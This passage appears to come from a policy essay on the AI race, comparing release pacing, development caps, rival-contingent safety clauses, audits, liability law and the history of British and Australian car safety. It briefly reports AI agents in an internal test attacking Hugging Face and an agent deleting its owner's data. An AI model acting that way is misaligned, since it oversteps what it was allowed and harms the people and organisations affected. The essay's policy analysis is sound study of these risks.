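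Others think only release needs pacing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, quoted in the newsletter Decadeseven, said, "If the product is not safe, just don't release it." A commentary in Observer argues that companies should keep developing more capable models and building data centres, but be more deliberate about when they release a model widely. It compares this with medicine, where laboratories develop dangerous compounds all the time but can't sell them until they pass safety tests.

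A company that delays a release can carry on with its research and needn't fall behind technically. But delaying a release addresses only the harm that comes from release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a rule about releases wouldn't have stopped them. Even during testing, an agent may have tools and a route to the internet. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, raises a similar problem with any checkpoint that depends on a model's measured abilities, which is that by the time a company measures them, the model already exists and someone could steal it.

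Limits on development have their own weaknesses. A cap on computing power would restrict development less each year as researchers learn to do more with the same chips. Rules that apply only to American companies won't slow anyone else. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. Thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests. He also points out that Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting an example of good practice pushes rivals to go faster, even though it may make them more careful.

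Gan's model supports Amodei's view that voluntary restraint isn't enough. If one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Financial Express similarly argues that OpenAI may lose its lead if it alone spends six more months on safety tests, whereas a rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage.

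A law would also avoid the risk that competition authorities could treat an agreement between companies to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take into account what their competitors do. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI updated its framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez, writing after the release of GPT-6 Astra, treats the clause as still in force.

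The argument for such a clause is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If one company sells an unprotected model that can help with cyber attacks, attackers will use it, and a rival's safeguards on an equally capable model prevent less harm than before. The argument doesn't work for accidents. When an agent deletes its owner's data, the damage is no smaller because another company's agent might have done the same to someone else.

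The clause can also lead companies to copy a rival's bad decision. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of loosening its safeguards for its own reasons. If the other two always follow the first to do so, each company's chance of loosening its safeguards rises from 10% to 27%.

Volunteers playing a simplified version of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) behaved much like this. They based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The game is only modest evidence about companies, which have boards, lawyers and regulators, but it suggests that a company that has fallen behind is the most likely to want a way out of its promises.

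The plan that Altman and Brockman published in November would instead let a company move to the next level of capability only after proving that its own safeguards work, whatever its rivals had done. OpenAI would have to drop or override its 2025 clause to follow that plan consistently.

### Making developers bear more of the harm

In the deployment model, society gains from better controls only if the developer bears enough of the harm. Audits and liability law are the main ways to increase the developer's share, but neither has increased it much so far.

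On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before by going faster. Audits could still lead companies to put more effort into safety. In the model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, even though the companies also race harder. Publishing the audits might lead customers and investors to punish a careless company, but the accord doesn't require publication.

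Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. According to thezvi, by early December the companies were giving evaluators only some of that access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Liability acts more directly, because a company that must pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Decadeseven compares AI developers with car makers, which test their products and recall faulty ones partly because injuries lead to expensive claims. Insurers can add pressure by charging more to a company that can't show how it manages its risks. American courts have not settled whether every AI system counts as a product under product liability law, though in 2025 a federal judge allowed claims about the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed. California has passed a law that stops defendants from arguing simply that the AI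 acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that has not passed, would allow product liability claims over AI in federal court.

Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and says companies that comply with new AI rules should still be liable for harm. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones. In October, Semafor reported on a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the part about whether federal rules override state law. Amodei's five principles were still proposals in early December.

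Amodei would make companies liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. A company that does take reasonable care would then pay nothing for the harm that remains, so it would have good reason to improve its controls but little reason to limit how widely it deploys the model. Better controls become a net loss when they lead to too much deployment. Making the company pay for all the harm it causes would give it reason to both improve controls and limit deployment, though it might also keep useful products off the market.

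No liability rule can make a company pay more than it owns. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. If a company of that size caused a $10 trillion disaster, it could pay for at most 15% of the damage. Liability can work well for harms such as deleted files and stolen passwords, but for the largest harms the developer would pay only a small share of the damage unless something else limits what the developer does.

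### A century of cars

Cars show what can happen when a dangerous technology spreads and its controls improve for decades. The investor Marc Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with Britain's red flag laws, which required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. The blog Crooked Timber recounts the laws' history. Parliament passed them for steam traction engines and dropped the flag in 1878, before the first petrol car. When it repealed the rest in 1896, England had at most a few dozen cars. A speed limit of 14 miles an hour followed and was soon raised to 20. Drivers largely ignored it, and the government abolished speed limits in 1931.

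In 1934, cars killed more than 7,000 people in Britain, although barely a tenth of households owned one. About 70% of the dead were pedestrians and cyclists, so the people who chose the speed bore a small share of the harm. In 1935 the government introduced a 30 mph speed limit in built-up areas, and this time the police enforced it, with more than 75,000 fines in the first full calendar year. Deaths fell by over 10% in the first year. Comparing two years can't rule out other causes, but the fall came before most improvements in cars and roads.

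Britain's annual road deaths have fallen from about 7,000 to fewer than 2,000, and deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by about 99%. If both falls start from the mid-1930s, they imply that people now travel roughly thirty times as far, though the 99% is rounded and the true multiple could easily be 20 or 50. In Australia, annual deaths have fallen by two thirds since 1970 and deaths per kilometre by 90%, which implies that people travel a little over three times as far.

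In both countries, use grew enormously and total harm still fell. The simple deployment model can't produce this result. Under its assumptions, harm per unit of use is b/(2s), which doesn't depend on the controls, so safer cars would never have reduced deaths per kilometre. Cars differ from the model in at least two ways. People have limited time to drive, so safer cars could not increase driving without limit. Governments also regulated how people used cars, not just the quality of the cars. They set speed limits, and Victoria's law requiring people to wear seat belts cut deaths by 13% in a single year.

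An AI agent doesn't take up its owner's time the way driving does, so customers may have far more work for agents than drivers had journeys to make. AI use could therefore keep growing well past the point where driving levelled off, and harm per task would have to fall even faster than deaths per kilometre did for total harm to fall.

Road deaths also came one crash at a time, so governments could count them each year and respond. Britain abolished its speed limit, saw the result and reversed the decision after four years. Regulators could learn in the same way from deleted files and minor break-ins, but not from a single irreversible catastrophe.
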